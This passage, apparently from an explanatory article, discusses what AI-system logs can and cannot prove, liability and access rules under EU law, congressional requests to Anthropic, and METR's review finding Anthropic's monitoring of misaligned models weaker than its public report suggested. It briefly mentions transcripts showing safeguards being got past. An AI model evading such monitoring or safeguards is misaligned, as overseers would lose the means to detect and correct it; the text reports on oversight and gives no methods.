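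Even a complete log can't show whether a policy was right. It can prove that the rule about payment cards blocked a refund and that the shop's manager approved the rule in November. Deciding whether the rule is fair to customers whose cards have expired requires a judgment about how a shop should treat people. A log also can't show what would have happened otherwise, such as whether an employee would have made the same mistake.

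It also does not determine who should bear the loss. That depends on contracts, consumer law and sometimes on who can most easily prevent or insure against the harm. Missing records can, however, weaken a company's legal position. Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after December 9, 2026, a court can order a company to disclose evidence about a product that injured someone, and presume that the product was defective if the company doesn't. The directive covers injuries and damaged property, but not a customer who has only lost $40.

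### Who may read the log

An employee who handles a complaint needs to see the records of one case, while a reviewer needs a sample with pseudonyms in place of names. Few people need to search every customer's messages, and the shop should log those searches too. Customers in the EU can ask the shop for the personal data it holds about them. For high-risk systems, Article 21 of the AI Act lets authorities demand the provider's automatically generated logs.

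People outside a company have to rely on what it agrees to share. In a follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, members of the US Congress complained that Anthropic would not give them information they had requested about its cybersecurity incidents. They asked Anthropic to commit to publishing a complete timeline and METR's full findings. They also pointed out that Anthropic began its transcript review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

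Companies have reasons to withhold records. Anthropic did not name the organizations in its October report, partly because naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems and partly because they asked not to be named. Transcripts can also contain personal data or show how someone got past a safeguard.

Giving an independent evaluator access to the records is a compromise, and METR's work shows how much difference the access can make. In October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But after seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its risk report, METR came to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the review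 have to trust METR on this point because they still can't read the examples.
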